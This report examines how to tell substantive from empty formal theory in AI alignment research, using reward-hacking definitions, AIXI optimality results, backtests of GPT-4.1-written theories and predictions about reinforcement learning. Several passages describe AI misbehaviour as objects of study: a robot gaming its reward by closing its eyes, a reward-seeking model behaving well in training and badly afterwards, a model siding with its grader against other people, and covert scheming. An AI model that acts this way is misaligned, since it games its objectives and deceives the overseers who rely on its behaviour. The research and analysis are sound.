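# Telling substantive formalism from vacuous formalism in AI-assisted alignment theory

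## What formal alignment theory is and how it can be empty

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what the people responsible for them intend. Alignment theory is the part of that work done through definitions and proofs. A theorist picks a mathematical object to represent an AI system, defines a property that a safe system ought to have, and tries to prove which systems have it, or that none can. This produces a formalism, which is a theory made up of definitions, notation and the results that follow from them.

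Engineers usually learn whether a machine is safe by running it, breaking it and fixing it. That is hard to do with the AI systems that worry alignment researchers most, the ones more capable than the people who would oversee them. Alex Altair, who works on the mathematics of idealised agents, argues in *Agent foundations* (2025) that powerful agents do not exist yet and that creating one for an experiment would be too dangerous to justify what researchers would learn. Even once such systems exist, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), nobody can safely put one in a position to do serious harm and then watch whether it does. Researchers instead rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results carry over. They need an argument to support that judgment, and a proof is the most rigorous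 kind available.

Public funders in Britain have taken up this reasoning. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, written for the research agency ARIA, Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs about how an AI behaves in them. In 2025, the alignment team at the government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced that it would look for "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a training process with enough resources (good human data, training time, network capacity) will yield a system that meets some specification. The team thinks tests on current models may be too weak as evidence and full verification of a real system too hard, so it wants these intermediate theorems, plus experiments to check that they apply to real models.

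### The parts of a formal theory

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses an example that illustrates the main concepts: a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The house is the robot's environment, which is whatever it acts on and gets information from. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action for every history of what it has done and seen. In this simple house, a policy can be written as a list of rooms to clean. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred ones. Suppose the owner's utility function gives one point for each clean room.

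The robot learns from a reward, a number that its designers can compute, and this reward may differ from the owner's utility function. In the best-known case, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.

Skalse and colleagues turn this worry into a definition. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy reward and the true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) < J_true(π′). That is, one policy scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. Suppose cleaning each of the three rooms is worth one point to the owner. If the designers give one point each for the attic and the bedroom but forget the kitchen, no such pair of room lists exists, because any gain on the proxy is worth at least one point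 to the owner and leaving out the kitchen loses at most one. If they give a point for the attic alone, the proxy and the true reward are hackable, because cleaning just the attic beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0 on the proxy but loses by 1 to 2 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may follow any policy at all, including policies that leave some choices to chance, then a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant. This conclusion depends on allowing every policy. For any finite set of policies, they prove that other kinds of unhackable pairs always exist. In the house example, suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and skips everything else. This policy averages half a point on the attic-and-bedroom proxy and half a point for the owner.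 Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner. So the proxy that was unhackable in the previous paragraph becomes hackable when the robot can choose at random.

A guarantee is a theorem whose conclusion is something people want from a real system. Here, the guarantee would be that getting better at the proxy never makes things worse for the owner, and the theorem shows how rarely that guarantee is possible.

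This formalism is substantive because it rules out a possibility one might well have expected to hold, that leaving a detail out of a reward is sometimes harmless for every policy. Skalse and colleagues also checked the trivial cases. They noticed that a constant reward, which gives the robot the same amount for cleaning as for standing in the hall, is unhackable against every other reward, so they set it aside and examined the cases that remained. Checking whether an idle or obviously bad system also satisfies a definition is called the trivial-case test, and it takes a few minutes.

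### Five kinds of emptiness

A theory can have all of these parts and still be uninformative. The economist Paul Romer called one version of this problem "mathiness" before language models could write proofs. Romer (2015), in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, criticized papers that mix words and symbols as real theory does but leave room for slippage between the two. Such slippage is one source of emptiness, and the others need different remedies.

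Sometimes a theorem is empty because its conclusion holds of everything. AIXI, an idealised learner designed by Marcus Hutter, was proved to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter (2015) then proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, including the policy of doing nothing. The earlier theorem is still true, but it does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy. The same fault can occur in a definition, where it is harder to see. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of algebra problems for Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, lists among its warning signs a file that defines the central concept as "True". Any theorem that the concept satisfies some condition is then trivial to prove.

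A theorem is also empty if nothing can satisfy its assumptions, because anything follows from a contradiction. Such a theorem still seems demanding. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives a one-line example: if a whole number is both below zero and above zero, then it has property P, for any P. A theorem about a robot that always obeys two owners who give opposite orders would be just as empty. Real cases are hard to spot. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal version of a textbook result about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, which are functions from optics. A check that translated the formal statement back into ordinary language passed it as faithful. Only a review of the proof revealed that two of its hypotheses contradicted each other.

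The word *vacuous* fits these two faults and no others: the claim is correct, and it excludes nothing. The remaining three are looser.

A theory may assume what it claims to prove. For example, it might assume that a robot's reward ranks policies exactly as its owner does, then conclude that a robot which maximises this reward does what its owner most wants. The deduction is valid, but the whole difficulty is in getting such a reward. This fault comes in degrees, because every valid proof only draws out what its assumptions contain, and some conclusions take much more work to derive than others. Language models seem prone to this fault. The alignment theorist Abram Demski reported in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) that AI-written proofs kept assuming the conclusion in one of their steps.

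A formal theory can also be empty because its terms are undefined. "The robot is safe while its harmony with the household stays above a threshold" looks like a testable condition, but testing it requires a rule for deciding whether a broken vase counts as disharmony or healthy adjustment. Without such a rule, no broken vase can count against the theory. Romer's example is a growth model by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott with an input named "location". It has no unit of measurement and refers to nothing a person could observe, yet McGrattan and Prescott assert that a country's supply of it is proportional to its number of residents. Romer asks whether an extra 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as an extra five-year-old, and the equations give no way to answer.

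Last, a theorem's informal reading, meaning what it is supposed to show in ordinary words, may claim more than the theorem proves. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues under the heading that alignment is not solvable, partly from results on the limits of general verification. Those results count against a single procedure that could certify every system in every open-ended setting. As the paper acknowledges, they leave open whether somebody can verify a particular, restricted system. A reader who remembers only the heading will therefore remember a claim that nobody proved. *Against Vibe Alignment* (2025), which criticizes its author's own alignment theory, describes the same move from "these architectures fail under these assumptions" to the claim that every workable architecture must look like his.

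The gap can also be purely mathematical. In another of Romer's cases, Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll proved that growth settles at a positive rate γ under an assumption that is hard to justify. They then said that a more plausible economy, where new knowledge arrives at some very low rate β, is observationally equivalent to the first. If time runs to infinity first, growth in both economies approaches γ. But at any fixed date, growth in the second economy falls towards zero as β shrinks. Every observation has a date, so the two economies look quite different to anyone measuring them.

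### Empty, false and immature

A false theorem is more useful than an empty one because we can learn something by refuting it, whereas an empty claim gives us nothing to refute. For example, the attic-only robot is a one-line counterexample to the false claim that any proxy giving reward for at least one room is unhackable.

Romer mentions a proof by Lucas that needs the fraction α/γ to be less than 1, although a formula on the same page implies that it is greater than 1. He calls this an ordinary oversight, not a sign of mathiness. If Lucas had listed α/γ < 1 among his hypotheses, the theorem would have been correct but vacuous, since no economy in the model could meet its conditions. Adding assumptions to fix a proof can therefore make the theorem vacuous, which is harder to notice than the original error.

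It is harder to tell an immature formalism from an empty one. Altair admits that his field is still working out which mathematical objects to study. On its *Computational Complexity Theory* page, UK AISI hopes that formalizing some intuitive idea in AI security will advance the subject as the formula for entropy advanced information theory, and it lists "honesty" among the notions that still lack a useful formal definition. A definition that nobody has a use for yet may or may not turn out to be the important one. A commenter under Altair's essay objected that people hear about the abstract mathematics that later proved useful but never about the much larger amount that did not.

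An immature definition can already sort cases. Entropy is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a two-headed coin, regardless of how anyone later uses the number. A definition that classifies every system the same way, or whose results depend on who applies it, has a problem that time will not fix. Researchers can also defend an empty theory as immature, and for a while that defense may be impossible to refute.

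### What language models changed

Writing out a formal theory used to take weeks. Someone who kept forty symbols consistent and derived results from them had probably thought about the subject, and had many chances to notice if nothing followed from the theory. Notation was therefore evidence of thought, though Romer's examples show that it was weak evidence.

The strength of polished notation as evidence of careful work depends on the chance that a careful theorist produces it, divided by the chance that a careless one does. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten careful theorists produce it and one in ten careless ones do. Seeing the notation then multiplies the odds that the work is careful by nine. If a language model raises the careless theorists' figure to nine in ten, the multiplier drops to one, and a reader can no longer infer anything from the notation about whether the work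 is careful, even though it looks the same.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024. Among papers without signs of AI assistance, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed venue. Among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex prose were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores at a large machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The study relied on an imperfect detector applied to abstracts, and it cannot establish cause. It also measured sentence length and syllables, not definitions and theorems. Extending the result to notation is a natural inference, because if complexity becomes a weaker signal when it takes less effort to produce, that should hold for symbols as well as sentences.

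*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason not to be alarmed. Across 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, it found that most trends continued and that the vocabulary of mathematical writing hardly changed. But the study counted words and left mathematical notation out of its measures of vocabulary and length, so it could miss a paper full of vacuous theorems.

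Romer was writing about economists who still had to produce their mathiness by hand, but he already saw that easy imitation might drive out real work, as bad used cars can drive out good ones when buyers cannot tell them apart. Readers who waste enough time on empty papers stop taking any mathematics seriously, authors then stop doing the hard work, and only the imitation survives.

*Against Vibe Alignment* warns that language models can also mislead authors, by smoothing away the difficulties in their definitions. Theorists often used to discover that an idea did not work by running into those difficulties. Without them, an author can produce slop, AI output that looks finished but lacks substance, and sincerely believe in it.

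Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria of success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, but most of the emptiness described above arises in the fuzzy task of deciding what the theorem implies about a real AI system, so better proofs alone will not restore the signal.

A reader can judge whether a theory has substance by several standards other than its notation. One is whether the theory commits its author to a prediction that could turn out to be false. Another is whether its theorems rule out any system that someone could have built. Readers who distrust the premises more than the proofs want the author to state every assumption and someone to test whether real systems satisfy it. Under a mechanical standard, a result counts once a proof checker has verified each step. The oldest standard is to trust a theory when a competent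 person has worked through it and takes responsibility for it.

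## Whether a theory must predict something observable

Karl Popper gave the best-known version of the demand for predictions. In 1919, he noticed that Alfred Adler's psychology could explain anything a person did. He later illustrated this with a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that both men suffered from feelings of inferiority. The first needed to prove that he dared commit a crime, and the second that he dared attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, required the sun to bend passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure, and the astronomers who photographed that year's eclipse could have measured a different value. Popper concluded that a scientific theory forbids some things, and that the more it forbids, the better it is.

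People who write theories with language models now face a more practical form of this demand. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, eggsyntax (2025) addresses readers who believe that they and a chatbot have discovered something important. eggsyntax advises them to get a second opinion from a fresh model, state a specific, quantitative hypothesis, and design an experiment that could show it to be false. They should then preregister the prediction, publishing it with the planned analysis before collecting any data, and run the experiment. The drafts that eggsyntax had read often made descriptive claims in terms too imprecise to imply anything concrete.

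### What a correct prediction is worth

A likelihood ratio gives the word "forbids" an exact meaning. The ratio is the probability of an outcome if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. This report used the same kind of ratio earlier to measure the worth of polished notation.

Suppose a household robot will break between zero and nine vases next month, and without a theory all ten numbers are equally likely. One theory allows only the number three. If the robot breaks three vases, the theory's odds go up by a factor of ten, because that outcome had a probability of 1 under the theory and 1/10 without it. If the robot breaks any other number, the theory is refuted. The theory of household harmony, which can count any broken vase as healthy adjustment, allows all ten numbers. Its probability is divided evenly among them, so each number gets 1/10, the same as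 without the theory, and its odds never change. In general, if a theory treats k of the ten outcomes as equally likely and forbids the rest, its odds go up by a factor of 10/k when one of those k outcomes occurs.

The harmony theorist will probably feel more successful than this, because when three vases break, the theory gives a convincing explanation of why it had to be three. But it would have explained seven just as convincingly. Counting each explanation as a full success amounts to giving each of the ten outcomes a probability of 1. Those probabilities add up to 10, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1.

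This is also the best argument for preregistration. Once the result is known, both theories can explain the three vases, and an outsider can't tell which of them would also have explained seven. A dated prediction shows what each theory ruled out before the result was known, when the prediction could still have turned out wrong.

A success that improves a theory's odds by a factor of ten can still leave the theory unlikely. If the odds against a new idea are a thousand to one, one such success brings them down to a hundred to one, and it takes three independent successes to reach even odds. This fits eggsyntax's warning that a theory which has passed its test is still quite likely to be wrong. If an older theory also allowed only three vases, the result gives no reason to switch to the new one, which is why eggsyntax tells readers to look for predictions that other theories don't make.

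Language models complicate this further by making specific theories as easy to produce as vague ones. Someone could generate ten theories in an afternoon, each allowing a different number of vases, and one would be certain to succeed. If they publish only that one, it will look like a bold prediction that came true, although the ten theories together ruled out no outcome. A preregistration is only informative here if it lists the whole batch.

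A theory can rule out many possible observations and still not be worth having. A commenter under eggsyntax's post gave the example of the theory that a certain classroom contains twenty people, which is worthless even though nobody has published it before and anyone can refute it by counting.

### Scoring AI-written theories against later papers

Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, tested predictions from thousands of AI-written theories. Running a new experiment for each would have cost far too much, so they used backtesting. They had a model write theories from what was known up to a certain date, then compared the theories with papers published afterwards.

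They started with 50 papers from AI and language-processing conferences and derived two questions from each. For every question, their system collected up to 100 relevant papers, extracted the findings and had GPT-4.1 propose theories. Each theory consisted of one or more laws (such as "X increases Y"), the conditions under which each law should hold, and the evidence for it. For comparison, they also had the model write theories without being given any papers. In both setups, they asked for accuracy in some prompts and novelty in others. This produced 2,856 theories. GPT-4.1 is an old model now, but its June 2024 knowledge cutoff left a year of later papers to use as input and six months of papers, from July to December 2025, to test the theories against.

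For each law, a language model wrote roughly five predictions and specified what experiment would count as a real test of each and which results would support or contradict it. The system then searched the later papers for such tests. *Precision* is the share of relevant papers that supported a prediction, averaged over the predictions that had any evidence. *Recall* is the share of laws for which the search found at least one relevant paper. GPT-4.1 also estimated how likely its own laws were to be true, and a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated their plausibility from 1 to 10.

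| How GPT-4.1 wrote the laws | Precision | Recall | Its own estimate | Judge's plausibility rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, from memory | 88% | 45% | 79% | 7.1 |
| For accuracy, with papers | 90% | 51% | 83% | 7.9 |
| For novelty, from memory | 34% | 4% | 67% | 5.0 |
| For novelty, with papers | 61% | 16% | 76% | 6.3 |

GPT-4.1 slightly underestimated how often its safe laws would succeed and greatly overestimated how often its novel ones would. For novel laws written from memory, its confidence was almost double the success rate. Both its estimates and the judge's ratings ranked the four groups correctly, so plausibility was somewhat informative. But the gap between the best and worst groups was only 16 points in the model's estimates, compared with 56 in precision. Someone relying on the model's confidence would have known that the novel laws were somewhat riskier, but not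 by how much.

The 34% figure is uncertain because only 34 of the novel laws written from memory had any relevant paper. Jansen and colleagues also note that negative results often go unpublished, which makes contradicting evidence harder to find and probably makes every group look better than it should.

High precision scores also need caution, because precision ignores how surprising a prediction was, and a theorist can score well by predicting the obvious. If informed people already gave an outcome a 90% chance, a correct prediction can raise a law's probability by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If they gave it 10%, the factor can be as high as ten. Reading a hundred papers barely improved the accuracy-focused laws, which suggests that many of them restated what the field already expected. The judge rated the novelty-focused laws as more specific (about 8 out of 10, against 5.3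 and 6.5), so they probably ruled out more outcomes. Their precision was lower, a trade-off Popper would have expected.

Because a language model wrote the predictions, the score can also depend partly on how the model interpreted the law. If the law is vague, a capable model can supply a precise interpretation that the theorist never committed to. For example, given a theory of household harmony, the model might define harmony as fewer than two broken vases.

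### A prediction about how training shapes motives

Most formal alignment theories have no series of later papers testing them. One recent exception concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a reward for each attempt and becomes more likely to do whatever earned a high reward. Researchers worry that this could produce reward-seeking, where the model habitually works out what will be rewarded and does that, whether or not the developers wanted it. Such a model might behave well throughout training and badly afterwards.

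Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to give common ground to a discussion that has so far relied on qualitative arguments, such as the one in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which uses a causal graph to reason about which patterns of thought training will favour.

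*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's frequency as the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and these get an average reward of 0.6 while the others get 0.4. If training makes each answer more or less common in proportion to its reward, the share that mentions the grader rises from 50% to 60%. The equation gives the same rise of 0.1, because the covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5. Mentioning the grader may not have caused the higher reward, since it could occur more often in answers that are good for other reasons.

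*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* first demonstrates this with a small simulated policy whose reward depends only on an answer's hidden quality. Traits that correlated positively with quality became more common, those that correlated negatively became less common, and the equation reproduced every curve. This match isn't evidence for a theory, because the equation is an identity in a system this simple and would have fitted any reward and any trait. The equation becomes testable in a real language model, where reinforcing one answer also changes how the model responds to other questions, so a covariance measured on a sample of answers might miss much of the change. The paper then runs this test on small language models.

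*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of how reward-seeking spreads, makes the falsifiable prediction that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick for one kind of coding problem is practiced only on that kind of problem, whereas working out what the grader rewards can be practiced on any kind of task. If reward-seeking helps on average and transfers between tasks at least as readily as ordinary skills do, then adding kinds of tasks eventually makes it dominant, even in a model that started with very little of it. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes, and in simulations the threshold is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

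Researchers could test the prediction by training copies of one model on, say, 5, 50 and 500 kinds of tasks until each copy stopped improving, then measuring reward-seeking. The prediction would fail if reward-seeking stayed level or declined as variety increased, even though reward-seeking helped on average and carried over between tasks. Researchers need to measure those two conditions before the main experiment. Otherwise a defender could dismiss any bad result by saying the conditions must not have held. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar test on small models built so that experimenters can measure or even set these quantities. The test would check whether reward-seeking needs less of a head start when training is more varied.

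Informed people disagree about the answer, so the prediction is worth testing. One commenter under the post argued that if a reward-seeking model still needs the ordinary skill for every task, then thinking about reward is extra work that training should remove. But a prediction that gives only a direction rules out fairly little. If "up", "level" and "down" were equally likely beforehand, a correct prediction would raise the theory's odds by a factor of three. Correctly predicting the slope of that straight line would be much stronger evidence.

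A related claim was measurable, so outsiders could test it quickly. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that as one model's training progressed, it sided more with its grader when the grader's wishes conflicted with other people's. By December, vigji had tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 as part of a course and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). This doesn't refute the prediction about variety, because vigji compared stages of training rather than more and less varied training, but it suggests that the July finding may not apply to every model.

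The definition of reward-seeking in *Physics of RL* also has an unresolved problem. Another commenter thought it merged two distinctions: whether a model plans ahead, and whether it treats the grading process as fixed or as something it can tamper with. Together these give four kinds of system, and the commenter found it unclear which ones counted as reward-seeking. Two teams could therefore measure different things and both report confirming the prediction. No experiment can fix that until somebody makes the concept more precise, which many theorists regard as their job.

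### Good work that predicts nothing

In a comment on eggsyntax's post, Charlie Steiner called the four-step test the post's weakest part. Steiner argued that people do science without a hypothesis when they survey what is out there, fit curves to data or build instruments. A new theory can make the same predictions as the old one and still be an advance because it is simpler. Someone can guess the right causal structure without any numbers, or work out a prediction and leave the experiment to others. Steiner thought that public preregistration was virtuous but optional, and that the four steps mainly help persuade sceptics who don't want to do much work themselves. Steiner would instead ask whether the author knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists.

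eggsyntax agreed with most of this and kept the rule anyway, because readers who have fooled themselves would take any exception as applying to them. That is a reasonable way to screen a flood of claimed breakthroughs. If only a handful in a thousand are real, and most of those can make a prediction, a strict rule loses very little. In alignment theory, though, a large share of the serious work consists of definitions and theorems that don't yet predict anything, so the same rule would throw out much of what it should keep.

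The post's exemption for pure mathematics covers alignment theorems only in part. No experiment with robots could refute the theorem of Skalse and colleagues that a simplified reward is almost never safe across all policies. But the lesson people draw from it, that designers of real robots should worry about every detail they leave out, is a claim about the world. If real training produced only a few kinds of policy, that lesson might be false even though the theorem would still be true.

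Another defence is that theories about superintelligence can't be tested on a superintelligence, for the reasons of safety and timing that Altair and Bowkis and colleagues gave. Even specialists in testing take this problem seriously. In its *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo Research said it would put less emphasis on testing current models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers don't share, and more on understanding whether and how scheming will arise in future systems. It explained that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do.

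This defence protects some theories better than others. The theory behind the variety prediction is meant for powerful future systems, but it also has consequences for small models that a laboratory can train this month. A theory whose effects appear only above some level of intelligence has no such consequences. It may still be substantive, because it rules out something a superintelligence might have done, but no evidence available today can make it more or less likely to be true. It is reasonable to consider such a theory, but there is little basis for being confident in it.

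### When a definition is a result

The most interesting defence is that a good definition can be an achievement in itself. In a 2022 essay on agent foundations, the alignment researcher John Wentworth called such definitions "true names". A true name captures what people mean so well that it still matches their meaning when a powerful optimiser optimises very hard for it. One of Wentworth's examples is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

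Suppose a robot knows a secret number, which is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and its designers don't want it to reveal anything about that number to visitors. They require zero correlation between the secret and whatever the robot displays. The robot displays the square of the number. The correlation is zero because the positive and negative cases cancel out, yet a visitor who sees a 0 knows the secret. The mutual information between the secret and the display is about 0.92 bits, out of the secret's 1.58. If the designers had required zero mutual information instead, no visitor could have used the display to improve on a blind guess. This is a theorem, so it can be proved without observing a robot. The 0.92 bits also show that the definition based on mutual information separates safe displays from this leaky one, which the definition based on correlation allowed.

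The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the early mathematical work on alignment, made a similar case under the name "deconfusion". Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, described deconfusion in 2018 as becoming able to think about a topic without constantly slipping into nonsense. His example was infinity. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were baffled by how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, and by what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. Georg Cantor later settled this by defining two collections as the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. If you add eight new items to the front of an endless list, you can still pair the longer list with the old one by matching each item with the one eight places further along. Subtraction has no single answer, because removing every number above eight from the counting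 numbers leaves eight of them, while removing the even ones leaves infinitely many. Cantor's definition also rules something out, since he proved that no pairing of the counting numbers with the points on a line can include every point.

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky defended such work the same year with a dialogue set in a world where people want to reach the moon but don't have calculus. Its theorists study how to fire a cannonball so fast that it circles the earth forever. They don't plan to travel by cannonball, but they argue that people who can't solve this problem aren't ready to aim a rocket at the moon.

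Betley (2026) makes a more modest case in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, arguing that good science often needs the right concepts first and that the ones researchers now use for present-day language models are probably holding them back. The work on reward-seeking supports this. A commenter who knew the behavioral selection model well credited *Physics of RL* with adding a concept the older model lacked, "learnability", which is how fast a motive's skill improves with training. UK AISI is also seeking help finding the right concepts through its funding programme. It says researchers see sudden jumps in ability and other regularities in training but have no concise, predictive theory of them, and one of its first questions is which variables such a theory should contain.

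### The sceptics, and what should count as success

Some critics doubt that proof-led alignment research is leading anywhere. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to read MIRI's papers. It concluded that MIRI's research agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other work it might fund, though it still gave MIRI half a million dollars. In a published debate in 2021, Yudkowsky relied on expected utility theory to forecast how advanced AI would behave. The researcher Richard Ngo raised Popper's question, asking which predictions the theory had got right in advance.

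MIRI's record partly supports the sceptics. At the end of 2020, the institute announced that the research push it had described alongside deconfusion two years earlier had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. This is evidence against that programme, but only weak evidence against theory in general. It also shows that research can be recognised as a failure without having made a prediction, provided the researchers know what they are trying to achieve and are willing to say that they haven't achieved it.

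The two sides are closer than they sound, because nearly everyone hopes that the theory will eventually predict something. eggsyntax calls exploration vital and asks only that people know when they are exploring. Steiner expects most claimed breakthroughs to need numbers and a comparison with existing data before they are useful to anyone. Betley judges concepts by whether they help people understand, predict and align models. The disagreement is over what should count as success for work that doesn't predict anything yet. On a strict reading of Popper, such work is preparation and earns no credit until a prediction comes true. For Wentworth and MIRI, a definition that clears up a real confusion is already a result, even if the prediction takes decades.

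The second view seems right about mutual information and infinity, but we know those definitions were good because of the theorems people later proved with them. A new definition has no such record, and a language model can write fifty in an hour, each with a one-paragraph argument that it is foundational and will lead to predictions. Excusing a theory from testing because it is "not yet predictive" would therefore excuse all fifty.

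A fair standard for this kind of work would be that its author can already name a question that the definition settles and that people who understood the subject had been unable to settle without it. For example, correlation and mutual information give different answers about the robot that displays a square, and anyone can check which is right. The present definition of reward-seeking doesn't fully meet this standard, since a careful reader could be unsure which of four kinds of system it covers, but further work could fix that. The theory of household harmony can't meet it in its present form, because it doesn't settle even the case of a single broken vase.

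## Theorems that rule nothing out

Popper judged a prediction by what it rules out, and mathematicians can judge a theorem's content in much the same way, even when no experiment bears on it. Pythagoras's theorem rules out a right-angled triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 6. A theorem that every policy of some type has a certain property rules out policies of that type that lack the property. If every policy has the property anyway, the theorem is vacuous.

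It is easy to miss that a theorem rules nothing out, even when no language model is involved. Thirteen years passed before anyone published a proof that one of the main optimality results for AIXI, Hutter's idealised learner, was empty.

### How every policy came to be optimal

AIXI has unlimited computing power. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less. AIXI isn't told which environment it is in, so it gives a starting weight to every environment that a computer program could simulate. The weight halves with every extra bit in the shortest program for the environment, so an environment with a 10-bit program starts with 32 times the weight of one that needs 15 bits. AIXI adjusts these weights as observations come in, and follows the policy with the highest weighted average reward.

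Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that agents of AIXI's kind are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy earns at least as much reward in every environment of the class and more in at least one. Because every environment has a positive weight, such a policy would have a higher weighted average reward than AIXI, but AIXI has the highest by definition. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as necessary for any agent that aims to be optimal.

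A small example shows what the condition can do and how it stops working. A household robot can either clean or stand idle. It might be in an ordinary house or in one where a baby is asleep and the owner wants quiet.

| | Reward in the ordinary house | Reward in the house with the baby |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that cleans | 1 | 0 |
| Robot that stands idle | 0 | 1 |

If the ordinary house is the only environment in the class, the idle robot isn't Pareto optimal, because cleaning earns more. If the class also includes the second house, where idling earns more, both robots are Pareto optimal, so the condition no longer distinguishes them.

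AIXI's class includes every computable environment, and Leike and Hutter showed that it always contains one like the house with the baby. If another policy might beat a given policy, however bad, across all environments, the two must choose different actions after some history, or they would get the same reward everywhere. The class contains an environment that produces exactly the first such history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the bad policy's next action and 0 forever if it does anything else.

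The bad policy earns more reward in that environment. Suppose a reward at step t counts for 1/2^t and the two policies first differ at step 3. They tie on the first two steps. From step 3 on, the bad policy collects 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + ..., which adds up to 1/4, while the rival collects nothing. The rival therefore does worse in at least one environment, so the bad policy is Pareto optimal.

Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because they defend a policy against its rivals. A program for one needs to store only one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if the policy isn't. It is also simple enough to belong to much smaller classes, so the condition would still rule nothing out if the class were a little smaller.

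The 2002 proof is correct and relies on AIXI's defining property, but its conclusion holds without that property. Checking the proof line by line would not have revealed this fault. The only way to notice it is to test whether the conclusion holds for some other policy.

### A score that depends on the programming language

Hutter and Shane Legg also defined an intelligence score as a policy's weighted average reward over all computable environments, using the same kind of weights as AIXI. AIXI gets the highest possible score. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents the score as a formal definition of machine intelligence, and says the main difficulty is that nobody can compute either AIXI or the score.

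Another difficulty is that the weights depend on the lengths of programs, which depend on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This matters less for pure prediction, because a predictor with such weights makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence, and switching machines changes that number by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that no such result can hold for AIXI.

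Their proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, they can choose a machine that gives a huge weight to one particular environment, which looks normal as long as the agent follows the policy but gives 0 reward forever once the agent deviates. If this environment has ten times the weight of all the others together, AIXI assigns a probability of 10/11 to getting nothing if it deviates, so its expected reward for deviating is at most 1/11. If it expects more than that from following the policy, it never deviates, and so never finds out that the punishment isn't real. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI could get stuck on a policy that is right a third of the time, even though tossing a coin would be right half the time.

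An AIXI built on one machine can get almost the lowest possible score on another machine's version of the test. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is also a machine whose version of the test gives that policy almost the maximum score.

This fault differs from the one in Pareto optimality, because the score does separate policies once the machine is fixed. Leike and Hutter give an example in which every policy scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. But which policies count as intelligent then depends on the choice of machine, and nobody has found a principled way to choose. Requiring a machine that some reference machine can imitate with a short program still leaves the choice of reference machine open. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) infers that if some class of machines is especially suited to learning, it can't be one that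 allows arbitrary weights. It adds that even in prediction, the bound on mistakes is finite but can be arbitrarily large for any particular sequence.

### What survives, and what people still cite

Some guarantees still hold. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it is following, though not of policies it never tries. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves a stronger guarantee for an agent that uses Thompson sampling. This agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if it were in that environment, and then picks again. In the long run, its expected reward approaches that of the best policy. AIXI doesn't have this guarantee, so the guarantee does rule something out.

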